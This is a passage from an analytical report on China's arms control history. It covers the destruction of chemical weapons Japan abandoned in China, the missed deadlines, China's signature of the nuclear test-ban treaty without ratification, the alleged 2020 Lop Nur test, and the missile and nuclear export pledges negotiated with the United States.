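For decades China dealt with the abandoned weapons largely by itself. By Deng and Evans's account, it destroyed or partly treated about 300,000 munitions. To make shells from elsewhere safe, officials in Dunhua county, Jilin province, also had two large pits dug for them at Haerbaling. This became the largest known burial site, and it is where Japan has had most of its work to do.

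Deng and Evans report that the two governments rarely discussed the subject before the treaty negotiations. They began talks in 1991, when both realised that the treaty would make the abandoning state responsible. Japan at first said that there was no proof the weapons were Japanese and that it had sent only agents such as tear gas to China. Joint surveys of the sites found mustard and lewisite, another blister agent, and Japan accepted that most of the munitions had belonged to its army.

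### The treaty duty and the 1999 agreement

The convention defines abandoned chemical weapons as those that a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without its consent. A party must destroy any that it left on another party's territory and provide "all necessary financial, technical, expert, facility as well as other resources". The country where the weapons are located has to provide only "appropriate cooperation". China could not rely on these rules until both it and Japan were parties.

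The treaty did not settle where or how Japan would destroy the weapons. According to the Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026), Japan acknowledged its duty in a July 1999 memorandum and promised to destroy them all. China agreed that Japan could do this on Chinese soil, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents as a concession. This helped both sides, since the alternative was to move corroded shells across the sea.

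The convention requires Japan to destroy the weapons but not to compensate the people they injured. Japan maintains that the two countries settled all war claims when they established relations in 1972. Chinese victims began suing in Tokyo in 1996 and won damages in 2003, but a higher court reversed the ruling in 2007.

### Four missed deadlines

The treaty originally gave Japan until April 2007 to destroy the weapons. In 1997 Japan offered to start with a temporary plant the following year, but the programme did not destroy its first munitions, in Nanjing, until October 2010, more than three years after the deadline.

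The Japanese Cabinet Office's progress report *遺棄化学兵器処理事業の進捗状況について* (2026) lists the extensions. In 2006 the OPCW moved the deadline to April 2012. It then approved new plans in 2012, 2017 and 2022, the last running to the end of 2027. China counts four missed deadlines, presumably 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022. A Japanese official quoted by Rappler, a Philippine news site, had given 2022 as the target for finishing work at Haerbaling.

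Excavation there did not start until 2012, and destruction did not start until December 2014. The pandemic stopped the work for a year. In October 2022, Japan brought in new detonation chambers with 12 times the capacity of the previous one, according to the paper it gave the OPCW (2023), and the number of weapons destroyed rose quickly.

| Date | Source | Recovered | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
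| March 2023 | Japan's Cabinet Office | 98,293 | 65,894 |
| March 2024 | Japan's Cabinet Office | 115,641 | 88,155 |
| March 2025 | Japan's Cabinet Office | 153,671 | 118,620 |
| 17 October 2025 | OPCW | 170,762 | 133,659 |
| March 2026 | Japan's Cabinet Office | 183,241 | 149,378 |

The figures in the first row still circulate. NTI dates them to May 2023, but they match Japan's totals for the end of March that year. In the three years since, Japan has destroyed more munitions than in all the years before. The Japanese and international counts agree closely. The OPCW's *Speech at the 26th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference (CWD)* (2024) also puts the number destroyed at 88,155. In its recent statements, China focuses on the delays and doesn't give a different total.

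Nobody knows how many of the abandoned weapons are left. In February 1992, while the treaty was still under negotiation, China told the Geneva conference that Japan had abandoned two million munitions, 1.8 million of them in Jilin. In 1996, a Japanese official put the Jilin figure at 700,000. The number declared to the OPCW for Haerbaling is 300,000 to 400,000, but Japan's Cabinet Office, in *ハルバ嶺事業* (2026), now estimates 100,000 to 200,000, based on what excavators have found. They had removed 100,163 by March 2026.

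Whether Japan finishes Haerbaling by the end of 2027 depends on that estimate. Crews recovered a record 27,369 munitions there in the last financial year and plan to stop digging in September 2027. At that pace they could clear a total of about 130,000 in time, but not 180,000. The head of the Japanese government's expert advisory panel said in June 2026 that the end was at last in sight.

Other parts of the plan have already slipped. Japan could not get land for a mobile plant at Xinzhou and had to move it to Taiyuan, so work due to end in 2025 will now run into 2027. At Liaoyuan, where two tanks hold a large quantity of agent, destruction was due to begin early in 2026, but full-scale recovery of the contents will not start until 2027. The 2027 deadline does not apply to munitions found outside Haerbaling since 2023, so the programme will continue even if Japan meets its main target.

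Each government blames the other. At an event in The Hague in November 2026, China said that Japan had cut the programme's budget by 22 percent that year and risked missing a fifth deadline, as Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports. The cut followed record spending of ¥58.1 billion the year before. China also accuses Japan of failing to say where the weapons are. In the panel's minutes, published by Japan's Cabinet Office as *第２６回遺棄化学兵器処理事業に関する有識者会議* (2026), a former head of the Japanese programme makes the same complaint about China, saying that it probably has the information but had been slow to share it when he asked.

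The work is also slow because crews lift rusted shells by hand, and the shells can leak. One leaked and injured a worker at Haerbaling in May 2026. But these physical difficulties don't fully explain the delay, since the programme destroyed no munitions in its first 13 years and over 30,000 in each of the last two.

### Was redress a reason to join?

The panel's chair recalled in the same meeting that China would not join the convention unless Haerbaling was dealt with. If he is right, China made redress a condition of joining. But this is one side's recollection almost thirty years later, and he conflated the condition with a declaration to the OPCW, which did not exist until the treaty took effect.

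The dates suggest that redress was probably not China's main motive. China had been negotiating the convention for about a decade before it seriously raised the abandoned weapons with Japan. After Japan ratified in September 1995, China only had to join for Japan's duty to destroy the weapons to apply on Chinese territory once the treaty was in force. China waited another 19 months and ratified on the same day as the United States, so it was evidently paying more attention to what the United States did than to what Japan did.

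The convention obliges each party to destroy chemical weapons on territory it controls, whoever made them. Without the clause on abandoned weapons, joining could have left China responsible for clearing up Japan's shells, at its own expense and under foreign inspection, which would have been very hard to defend at home. China therefore probably needed the clause before it could sign, even though it decided when to ratify for other reasons. Japan had spent about ¥587 billion on the cleanup by March 2026.

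The diplomatic benefit came later. China has invited delegations from the OPCW's Executive Council to see the sites seven times since 2013, most recently in September 2026. OPCW members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, and the organisation says the world cannot be rid of chemical weapons until those abandoned in China are gone. China once feared the treaty's inspections, but now regularly asks for stricter supervision as the injured party.

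## The nuclear test ban: signed under pressure, never ratified

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty had not banned. China had to give up more under it than under any agreement it had joined before, because it was still improving its nuclear weapons and had tested them far less than its rivals. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, counts 45 Chinese tests by 1996, against 1,054 American and 715 Soviet ones, and adds that the Chinese tests used poorer measuring instruments. A ban would make that gap permanent. China signed anyway, after testing throughout the negotiations.

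### Testing during the talks

The talks opened in Geneva in January 1994, a month after China joined the rest of the UN General Assembly in asking for them. Russia, the United States and Britain had already stopped testing, and France had paused. China tested six times between June 1994 and July 1996, which Gill and Medeiros calculate was more than double its average rate. They see another sign of hurry in its tests in July and August, months in which it had never tested before. China had tested about as fast once before, with nine explosions between October 1975 and December 1978, but it faced no deadline then.

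China did little in the first 18 months of the test ban talks. Johnson, an analyst who was following them, suggests in *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom* (1996) that China may have entered the talks hoping they would collapse. Some of its early proposals looked to her like placeholders. China could keep quiet because France attracted most of the criticism, first by slowing the talks and then by resuming its tests in the Pacific in September 1995.

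### What China asked for and what it got

China's most conspicuous demand was an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for uses such as excavation or mining. Almost every other government opposed this, since a country can learn much the same things from a peaceful explosion as from a weapons test. India had called its 1974 explosion peaceful. In June 1996 China gave way in return for a clause that lets a conference of the parties consider every ten years whether to allow such explosions, though all the parties would have to agree. Johnson thought this too unlikely to matter. She suspected that the demand was a smokescreen that let China appear flexible at the end while holding firm on monitoring and inspections.

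Gill and Medeiros think the demand also gave the weapons programme more time. On 8 June 1996 China carried out its 44th test and announced that it would hold only one more before stopping. It then quickly dropped its main objections to the treaty.

The arguments over monitoring were more serious. The United States wanted to be able to request an inspection based on any evidence it had, including data from its own satellites and seismic stations. China, India and Pakistan at first wanted to exclude all such national intelligence, arguing that it was biased and that most countries had no access to it. American newspapers gave the bias argument some support in early 1996 by printing accusations against China and others, based on intelligence sources that nobody publicly confirmed. China's ambassador at the talks, Sha Zukang, had taken part in the Yinhe search.

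China lost most of this argument. The treaty allows a government to use its own technical intelligence as long as it gathered the information without violating international law. When it signed, China added a statement objecting to the use of espionage.

China did better on inspections. The United States, Britain and France wanted an inspection to go ahead almost automatically unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it. China wanted each inspection to need the approval of two thirds of the council. Under the final text, 30 of the 51 members must approve an inspection, which is halfway between a bare majority (26) and two thirds (34). An inspection is therefore blocked if 22 members vote against it or abstain. China had lost this argument over the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it takes three quarters of the council to stop an inspection, but this time Russia, India, Pakistan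 and Israel also wanted the council to approve each one.

China also got its way on when the treaty would take effect. Along with Russia, Britain and France, it insisted that all eight states thought able to test, including India, Pakistan and Israel, must ratify first. The United States preferred to require 40 ratifications, including those of the five nuclear-weapon states. The final rule required all 44 listed countries to ratify. It was mainly meant to ensure that India joined, but it also gave each of the 44, including China, the power to stop the treaty from taking effect.

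India refused to accept the result of the Geneva negotiations, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Two weeks later China became the second country to sign, after the United States, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China had wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but the treaty contains no such promise.

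### The pressure to stop

France carried out its last test in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing during the final months of negotiations on a test ban. Most of the developing countries that China claimed to speak for wanted it to stop. In December 1995, it had felt obliged to oppose a General Assembly resolution calling for an end to testing, which put it at odds with many of them. When China announced its moratorium on 29 July 1996, the day of its last test, it said the decision was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

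China's neighbours to the west also complained about its test site at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang. The governments of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which are not far from the site, lodged formal protests about the environmental damage, and crowds demonstrated outside Chinese embassies in their capitals. In July 1996 President Jiang Zemin said that China understood these concerns, but maintained there was no evidence of harm.

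Japan was the only government to penalize China for its nuclear tests. After the test of May 1995, it suspended its grants to China. In August the Japanese parliament passed a resolution of protest, and the government then froze the grants for the rest of the year. According to Gill and Medeiros, some analysts believed that China cancelled a test in the autumn of 1995 to avoid losing more aid. Japan considered extending the freeze to its cheap loans after the July 1996 test, but did not. After China signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating a new loan package of about $5.3 billion, and in March 1997 Japan said it would restore the grants.

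The aid cut probably had a limited effect. Most of Japan's money came as loans, which it never cut, and China tested three more times after the first suspension. The threat of losing the loans if China kept testing after 1996 may have mattered more. But China announced in June, before Japan discussed the loans, that it would stop testing by September.

### The dispute in Beijing

China's weapons laboratories and much of the army wanted to keep testing. They did not oppose a ban in principle but argued that China was "not technically ready" for one. American scientists could use data from over a thousand tests, advanced computers and a large budget to keep their warheads reliable without explosions. Chinese scientists had much less to work with. They also expected the United States to build missile defences, which would make it harder for China's small arsenal to survive an attack and hit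 back. Some civilians were doubtful too. Early in 1996 Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable".

The Foreign Ministry led the other side. According to people Gill and Medeiros interviewed, the ministry argued that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake and that its diplomats would have less room to manoeuvre if it stayed out. It also said the treaty would help persuade other countries not to build nuclear weapons, encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further, and create calmer conditions for China's economy to grow. Sha was especially active in making this case to the generals.

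Zou Yunhua, an army officer on the negotiating team, wrote as early as 1994 that a test ban was inevitable, so the split was not simply between soldiers and diplomats.

The leadership sided with the Foreign Ministry and rejected the military's request for more tests. When it announced the moratorium, it took care to praise the weapons programme's scientists and soldiers at length for their "indelible historical feats". Gill and Medeiros note that the government justified the decision in terms of national interest. They found no sign that its leaders had come to believe in arms control for its own sake.

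In *Social States*, the political scientist Johnston (2007) presents the test ban as one of the main cases of a government cooperating against its material interests. The ban kept China behind the United States in warhead design, and no government threatened China with trade sanctions if it stayed out. But staying out risked China's standing, especially among developing countries that had heard it call for disarmament for decades. Johnston calls this kind of pressure social influence. Japan did impose a small material penalty through its aid, which complicates his argument.

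### Had China finished the tests it needed?

A less flattering explanation is that China signed because its scientists had got what they wanted from testing. The order of events fits this explanation, since China tested rapidly, raised objections that slowed the talks, announced a final test and then withdrew the objections. In June 1996, Johnson described China's testing programme as nearly complete.

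Later disclosures gave this view some support. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, including that of the W-88, the most advanced in the American arsenal. The Chinese government denied it. To show that it had no need to steal, it said its own scientists had learned how to build neutron bombs and smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. If so, by 1996 China's leaders may have felt fairly safe giving up tests. But in 1999 the government had an obvious reason to exaggerate what its scientists had done on their own. The value of any stolen information is also disputed. Arnett, in a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, adds that by then missiles and other delivery systems mattered more than new warheads, and the treaty left China free to improve those systems.

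The weapons scientists were still asking for more tests in 1996, which suggests they did not think they had finished. China's leaders said from the beginning of the talks that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996. Gill and Medeiros infer that the leaders had decided in principle to sign by 1993 or earlier, perhaps assuming that China could go on testing until the treaty took effect or under the exemption for peaceful explosions. On this reading, the scientists fitted in as many tests as they could before a deadline set by the politicians.

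China's concern for its image explains better than its last six tests why it agreed to a ban at all, when its own experts said the ban would hurt. The tests made that harm bearable, and they explain why China became cooperative only in June 1996.

### Why China has not ratified

Britain and France ratified the treaty in 1998, and Russia did in 2000. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Senators worried about whether American warheads would stay reliable without testing, and whether anyone could verify a ban in Russia and China. The Chinese government sent the treaty to its legislature, which has still not approved it.

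China has never fully explained the delay. The Foreign Ministry's account of the treaty lists China among the countries that have not ratified, but gives no reason. Most outsiders assume that China is waiting for the United States. That is plausible, since China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day as the Americans. India's absence from the treaty is another possible reason. Johnson predicted in 1996 that China would take it into account, and two years later India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

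Ratifying would change little in practice. In Rombach's view, China's signature already obliges it not to test. The treaty would still not take effect, because it also needs ratification by eight other countries on the list. The United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States. China could therefore win some praise by ratifying, without opening Lop Nur to inspectors. Its long delay suggests that it wants to keep the option of testing again if the United States does.

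The treaty's monitoring network is already operating. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs it from Vienna, has certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities. They detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Some are in China. Their data stopped reaching the CTBTO in 2018, after the stations had been certified, while the CTBTO was negotiating contracts with their Chinese operators. The data flow resumed in August 2019. The US State Department accused China of blocking the data, but the cause may have been an innocent dispute over contracts.

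### What "zero yield" means

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. The nuclear powers argued about this for a year and a half. According to Johnson, the United States wanted to allow experiments that released as much energy as 1.8 kilograms of TNT. Britain would have settled for about 50 kilograms, Russia wanted 10 tons and France up to 300 tons. China officially took the strictest position, that experiments should release no nuclear energy at all, although it said little about the subject. In August 1995 the United States and France accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and the others followed.

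Governments call this standard "zero yield", but the name is slightly misleading because the standard allows experiments that release a tiny amount of nuclear energy. In a nuclear explosion, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. If each round of splitting causes a larger one, the reaction is "supercritical" and grows by itself. The standard bans any experiment that reaches this point, however little energy it releases. Scientists may still blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives if the chain reaction dies out. The United States has carried out 34 of these "subcritical" experiments in Nevada since 1992. Rombach puts the nuclear energy released in each at the equivalent of about 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

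Experts disagree on how firmly other countries accepted the zero-yield standard. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, say there is no agreed definition and call zero yield a mainly American interpretation. The wording matters more for small explosions than for large ones, since an experiment just over the line and one just under it could look identical from outside the tunnel.

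### The test alleged in 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Geneva disarmament conference that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosions. He gave one date, 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons, according to the text of his speech in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

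DiNanno said China had hidden the explosions by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity. The hot gas expands into the empty space before it pushes on the rock, so a weaker shock wave travels through the ground.

Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave more details on 17 February. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports that the evidence was a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He would not say whether the United States had other intelligence. According to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a group of Californian earthquake specialists, China's known tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, so even the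 weakest shook the ground over a hundred times harder than the event recorded in Kazakhstan.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States had invented it as a pretext for resuming its own tests. China had some grounds for suspicion, although these don't show that the accusation is false. In October 2025, President Donald Trump had said that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he made the accusation. American law also lets the United States resume testing if another state tests.

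### What the independent evidence shows

Floyd (2026) responded on the day of DiNanno's speech in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. He said that the CTBTO's network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. In a second statement, on 17 February, Floyd (2026) said that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He said both were far below that level, and the network's data alone could not show what had caused them.

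He also gave coordinates, which put the two events about 60 kilometres apart and, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* points out, more than 100 kilometres from the former test site. Location estimates for such faint signals can be badly wrong, so the coordinates do not clear China, but they hardly support the claim that the signal came from Lop Nur.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found the signal. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it tends to produce strong compression waves and weak sideways ones, and NORSAR saw this pattern. But a natural earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Earthquakes do happen close to the test site. One of magnitude 4.8 struck in February 2022, and *The 27 February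 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that it looked more like earlier earthquakes than like past nuclear tests. It was large enough for many stations to record, which made it much easier to identify.

Rodgers and Bermudez at CSIS compared satellite images of the northern tunnels at Lop Nur taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. A test could still have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in a tunnel that showed nothing on the surface. Other images show that China has built roads, power lines, explosives stores and at least one new tunnel at the site in recent years. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the American claim seriously partly because of this construction. But the United States and Russia have done similar work at their own test sites.

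Rombach goes furthest towards accepting the accusation. He places the event directly under the test site and treats the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity. The State Department estimates that the signal matches an explosion of about 10 tons in solid rock. A cavity can reduce the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, so Rombach concludes that the real explosion was 200 to 400 tons, too large for the ordinary explosives used in permitted experiments. But this argument assumes that there was a cavity, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without one, 10 tons of conventional explosives could have produced the signal.

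The type of rock adds more uncertainty. Salt cavities muffle explosions better, by a factor of 70 in the best recorded case. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other hard rock.

If China did test, it had plausible reasons. Small explosions can show whether a warhead would go off by accident, and explosions of a few hundred tons can help scientists develop more compact weapons. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that a safety experiment could have gone wrong. An American one in 1957 unexpectedly produced a 500-ton explosion.

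### Why the dispute is hard to settle

The treaty bans any test that starts a growing chain reaction, even if it releases almost no energy, but the worldwide network reliably detects only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. This leaves a large range of smaller tests that a country could conduct with little risk of being caught, though better methods could narrow it. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes a technique that can detect much weaker events by comparing new signals with recordings of earlier events from the same area. Experts at an American weapons laboratory think that such comparisons could reveal explosions of only a few tons at known test sites. Even then, seismic waves could at best show that there was an explosion, not that it was nuclear.

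Inspectors on the ground could look for a cavity, a collapsed tunnel or leaking radioactive gas. The treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force, which it is not, partly because neither the United States, which made the accusation, nor China, the accused, has ratified it. Even if it were in force, the United States would need 30 votes on the council to approve an inspection, more than it wanted the treaty to require in 1996.

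China could also do more to show that it is not testing, even without the treaty in force. Yeaw said that during talks China had refused to let others place seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site, according to Newsday. The Biden administration had earlier invited observers from the other nuclear-weapon states to Nevada, and China and Russia declined. These refusals make China's denials harder to believe, but they do not prove that it has tested, since it has always been secretive about its nuclear forces.

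China has continued to present itself as a model of restraint. In July 2026, *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, celebrated 30 years of China's testing moratorium. In September, the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), reported quiet talks between the United States and China about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. On September 30, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. The experiment imitated a muffled nuclear blast of the kind the United States accuses China of hiding, as Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

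Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by early October the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed visits to Lop Nur, Nevada and the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya. They suggested limiting what visitors could see, which might make the visits easier for China to accept.

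## Export pledges traded with the United States

China's promises to limit missile and nuclear exports came mostly from private bargaining with the United States, whereas it accepted the test ban after talks among dozens of governments. The United States would impose or threaten sanctions, China would give a pledge, and the United States would ease the pressure. The two governments would then disagree about what China had promised.

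An early bargain concerned Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which China sold to Iran during the Iran–Iraq war. In October 1987 the United States froze a planned relaxation of its controls on technology sales to China. By March 1988 China had privately promised to stop exporting Silkworms to Iran, and the United States ended the freeze. Gill and Medeiros report that China kept helping Iran make its own version of the missile.

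### The threshold and the annex

The terms of the later missile bargains came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six allies set up in April 1987. It restricts exports of missiles that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km.

Like other export-control clubs, the MTCR has guidelines and a list of goods, called the annex. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kan 1996), a report for the US Congress, describes the annex's two categories. Category I covers complete missiles, their major sections and the factories that make them. Category II covers parts, materials and equipment, many of which also have civil uses.

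A government that accepts the guidelines but not the annex can therefore decide for itself which parts and materials to control. According to Gill and Medeiros, this was China's largest loophole. For example, China could say it had kept its word even if a Chinese firm sold a special steel used in missiles. Chinese officials said they had their own control list but would not show it to American negotiators. The State Department said in 1996 that China would follow both the guidelines and the annex, but a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress China accepted only the guidelines.

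The MTCR has no penalties, but American law requires sanctions on foreign firms that knowingly trade in annex items for missiles above the threshold, unless the president waives them. The sanctions are much harsher for Category I items.

### 1991–92: a promise by letter

In the 1980s China cut its military spending, and three research academies that were short of money developed missiles for export. One of these was the M-11, which Pakistan ordered in 1988. In April 1991 newspapers reported that American intelligence had seen M-11 launch vehicles in Pakistan. In June the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies and stopped sending China fast computers, missile technology and satellites. The satellite ban threatened China's business of launching American-built satellites on its own rockets, which earned it money and prestige.

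Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing in November. He told a news conference, with no Chinese official beside him, that China intended "to observe the MTCR guidelines and parameters". He understood this to cover the M-11 and the longer-range M-9 missiles. A Chinese spokesman said only that China "may consider" observing them. The Americans asked for a firmer commitment, and on 1 February 1992 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent Baker a letter, which neither government published. Later that month China said publicly that it would follow the existing rules in exporting "missiles and missile technology" only after the United States lifted the sanctions, which it did on 23 March.

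Despite the promise, China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992, according to testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, quoted in Kan (2002), *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. China and Pakistan denied it. The promise also referred only to the MTCR's "existing" guidelines. When the MTCR's members extended those guidelines in January 1993 to missiles meant for chemical and biological weapons, China did not accept the change.

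### 1994: a ban on complete missiles

In August 1993 the Clinton administration sanctioned Pakistan's defence ministry and 11 Chinese organisations, but only for trading M-11 missile parts. If it had found that China had sent complete missiles, that would have triggered harsher sanctions. China threatened to withdraw its promise. A week later an American official said the United States was ready to negotiate a waiver, and the satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta soon lobbied hard for one.

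On 4 October 1994, this time in a public statement signed by both foreign ministers, China promised not to export "ground-to-ground missiles" that were "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Press reports put the M-11's range at about 290 km, just under the threshold, but a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. The words "inherently capable" closed this loophole by testing how far a missile could carry 500 kg, whatever range and payload the seller advertised. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) adds that China had accepted a complete ban, whereas the MTCR has only a strong presumption against such sales. The United States lifted the sanctions on 1 November.

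But the United States had imposed those sanctions over missile components, and the new ban mentioned only missiles. Scherr reported in *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (1994) that Secretary of State Warren Christopher said the ban also covered components. The text partly supports him, because both governments reaffirmed the MTCR guidelines, which call for restraint in selling components. However, it does not mention the annex, and the State Department left China's acceptance of the current guidelines for later talks.

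China's exports after 1994 fitted the narrower reading. American intelligence agencies concluded that China was giving Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile factory. Work on the factory began in 1995, and the agencies disagreed about whether it would make complete M-11s or only major parts. The CIA also found that between mid-1994 and mid-1995 China had sent Iran dozens or perhaps hundreds of guidance systems, along with computerised machine tools.

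China could defend much of its work in Iran by pointing to the M-7, a missile with a range of only 180 km. Gill and Medeiros think American pressure probably stopped China from selling Iran complete M-9s and M-11s. But they cite reports that Chinese companies supplied production technology for the guidance and engines of the Shahab-3, an Iranian missile with a range of well over 1,000 km.

### 2000: a wider promise, and a list in 2002

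For years the United States avoided deciding whether China had sent Pakistan complete M-11 missiles. Most intelligence analysts believed the missiles were in crates at an air base in Sargodha. In September 1999 the CIA said publicly that Pakistan had them, but the State Department replied that it needed "a high standard of evidence" before imposing sanctions. It made the finding only in November 2000, eight years after the reported delivery, and waived the sanctions at the same time.

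The waiver was part of a third missile bargain. The United States had stopped processing licences for satellite launches on Chinese rockets in February 2000, and Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran continued. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) quotes an American official as saying, "We were going to have to do something." On 21 November China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, defined by the same 500 kg payload and 300 km range. It also promised to publish a full list of missile-related goods that firms would need a licence to export. This covered the parts and know-how missing from the 1994 ban.

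Less than an hour later, the United States announced that it would resume processing satellite licences and waive sanctions for China's past transfers. It sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian buyers instead, which had little effect because they were already under other American sanctions. One official suggested to Scoblic that China may also have wanted to thank President Clinton for getting Congress to grant it permanent normal trade relations that autumn.

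The State Department stressed in a statement published by the Acronym Institute that the waiver did not cover later transfers. According to the Washington Times, a Chinese company sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts in the first months of 2001. China was exempting contracts it had signed before the pledge, but American officials did not accept this exemption. On 1 September 2001 the United States sanctioned the company, China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. American law defined the target of the sanctions so broadly that they blocked satellite exports to all of China for two years.

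China published the promised list on 25 August 2002, 21 months after the pledge. It modelled the list on the MTCR's (Kan 2015, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*), but this did not get China into the MTCR. The list largely settled the argument over which goods China controlled, and disputes since then have been mostly about enforcement.

### The link to Taiwan

China repeatedly tried to make its restraint depend on American arms sales to Taiwan. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States said it would gradually reduce these sales. In September 1992, President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and China withdrew from talks among the permanent members of the Security Council on limiting arms sales to the Middle East.

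China reportedly delivered M-11s to Pakistan two months after the F-16 sale. Although the timing makes the delivery look like retaliation, the sale probably at most hastened a delivery that China had already planned. Pakistan's contract dated from 1988, and American intelligence had seen the launchers there in 1991.

In 1998, according to the Far Eastern Economic Review, China offered to stop missile sales to Iran if the United States promised not to sell Taiwan missile defences, but the two sides did not agree. In April 2001, the Carnegie Endowment reported, China warned that planned arms sales to Taiwan could damage its cooperation on nonproliferation. In 2002 a Chinese official called such sales "also a kind of proliferation".

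The comparison between China's missile pledges and the 1982 communiqué on American arms sales to Taiwan has some basis, since both were political promises rather than treaties. But linking the two has not won China the limits it wanted on American sales. It has mainly given China a reason to stop talking, as in July 2024, when it suspended arms control consultations with the United States over Taiwan.

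### Ring magnets for Pakistan

The nuclear bargains of 1996–98 followed the same pattern. Between December 1994 and mid-1995, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation sent 5,000 ring magnets, worth only about $70,000, to Pakistan's Kahuta laboratory, which enriched uranium without international safeguards. The Washington Times disclosed the sale in February 1996. Secretary of State Warren Christopher then had the US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers pay for American goods, suspend new financing for deals in China. Boeing and Westinghouse warned the White House that sanctions would hurt their business there.

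The Clinton administration was divided. The CIA's director thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, while trade officials said there was no solid proof. China's leaders said they had not known about the sale. On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions, and the next day China declared that it would "not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities". The pledge was broader than the NPT's export rule because it covered help of any kind. But it did not mention ring magnets, and American officials said China had refused to make its fuller private assurances public.

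Another dispute began in September 1996, when the CIA reported that the same Chinese company had sold a special furnace and diagnostic equipment to unsafeguarded facilities in Pakistan. The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken its promise, but did not say publicly whether the goods had arrived before or after 11 May.

### Iran and the 1985 nuclear agreement

The United States had more to offer China over Iran. The two countries had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985 that would let American companies sell reactors to China. But Congress required the president to certify first that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons, and no president did so for 12 years.

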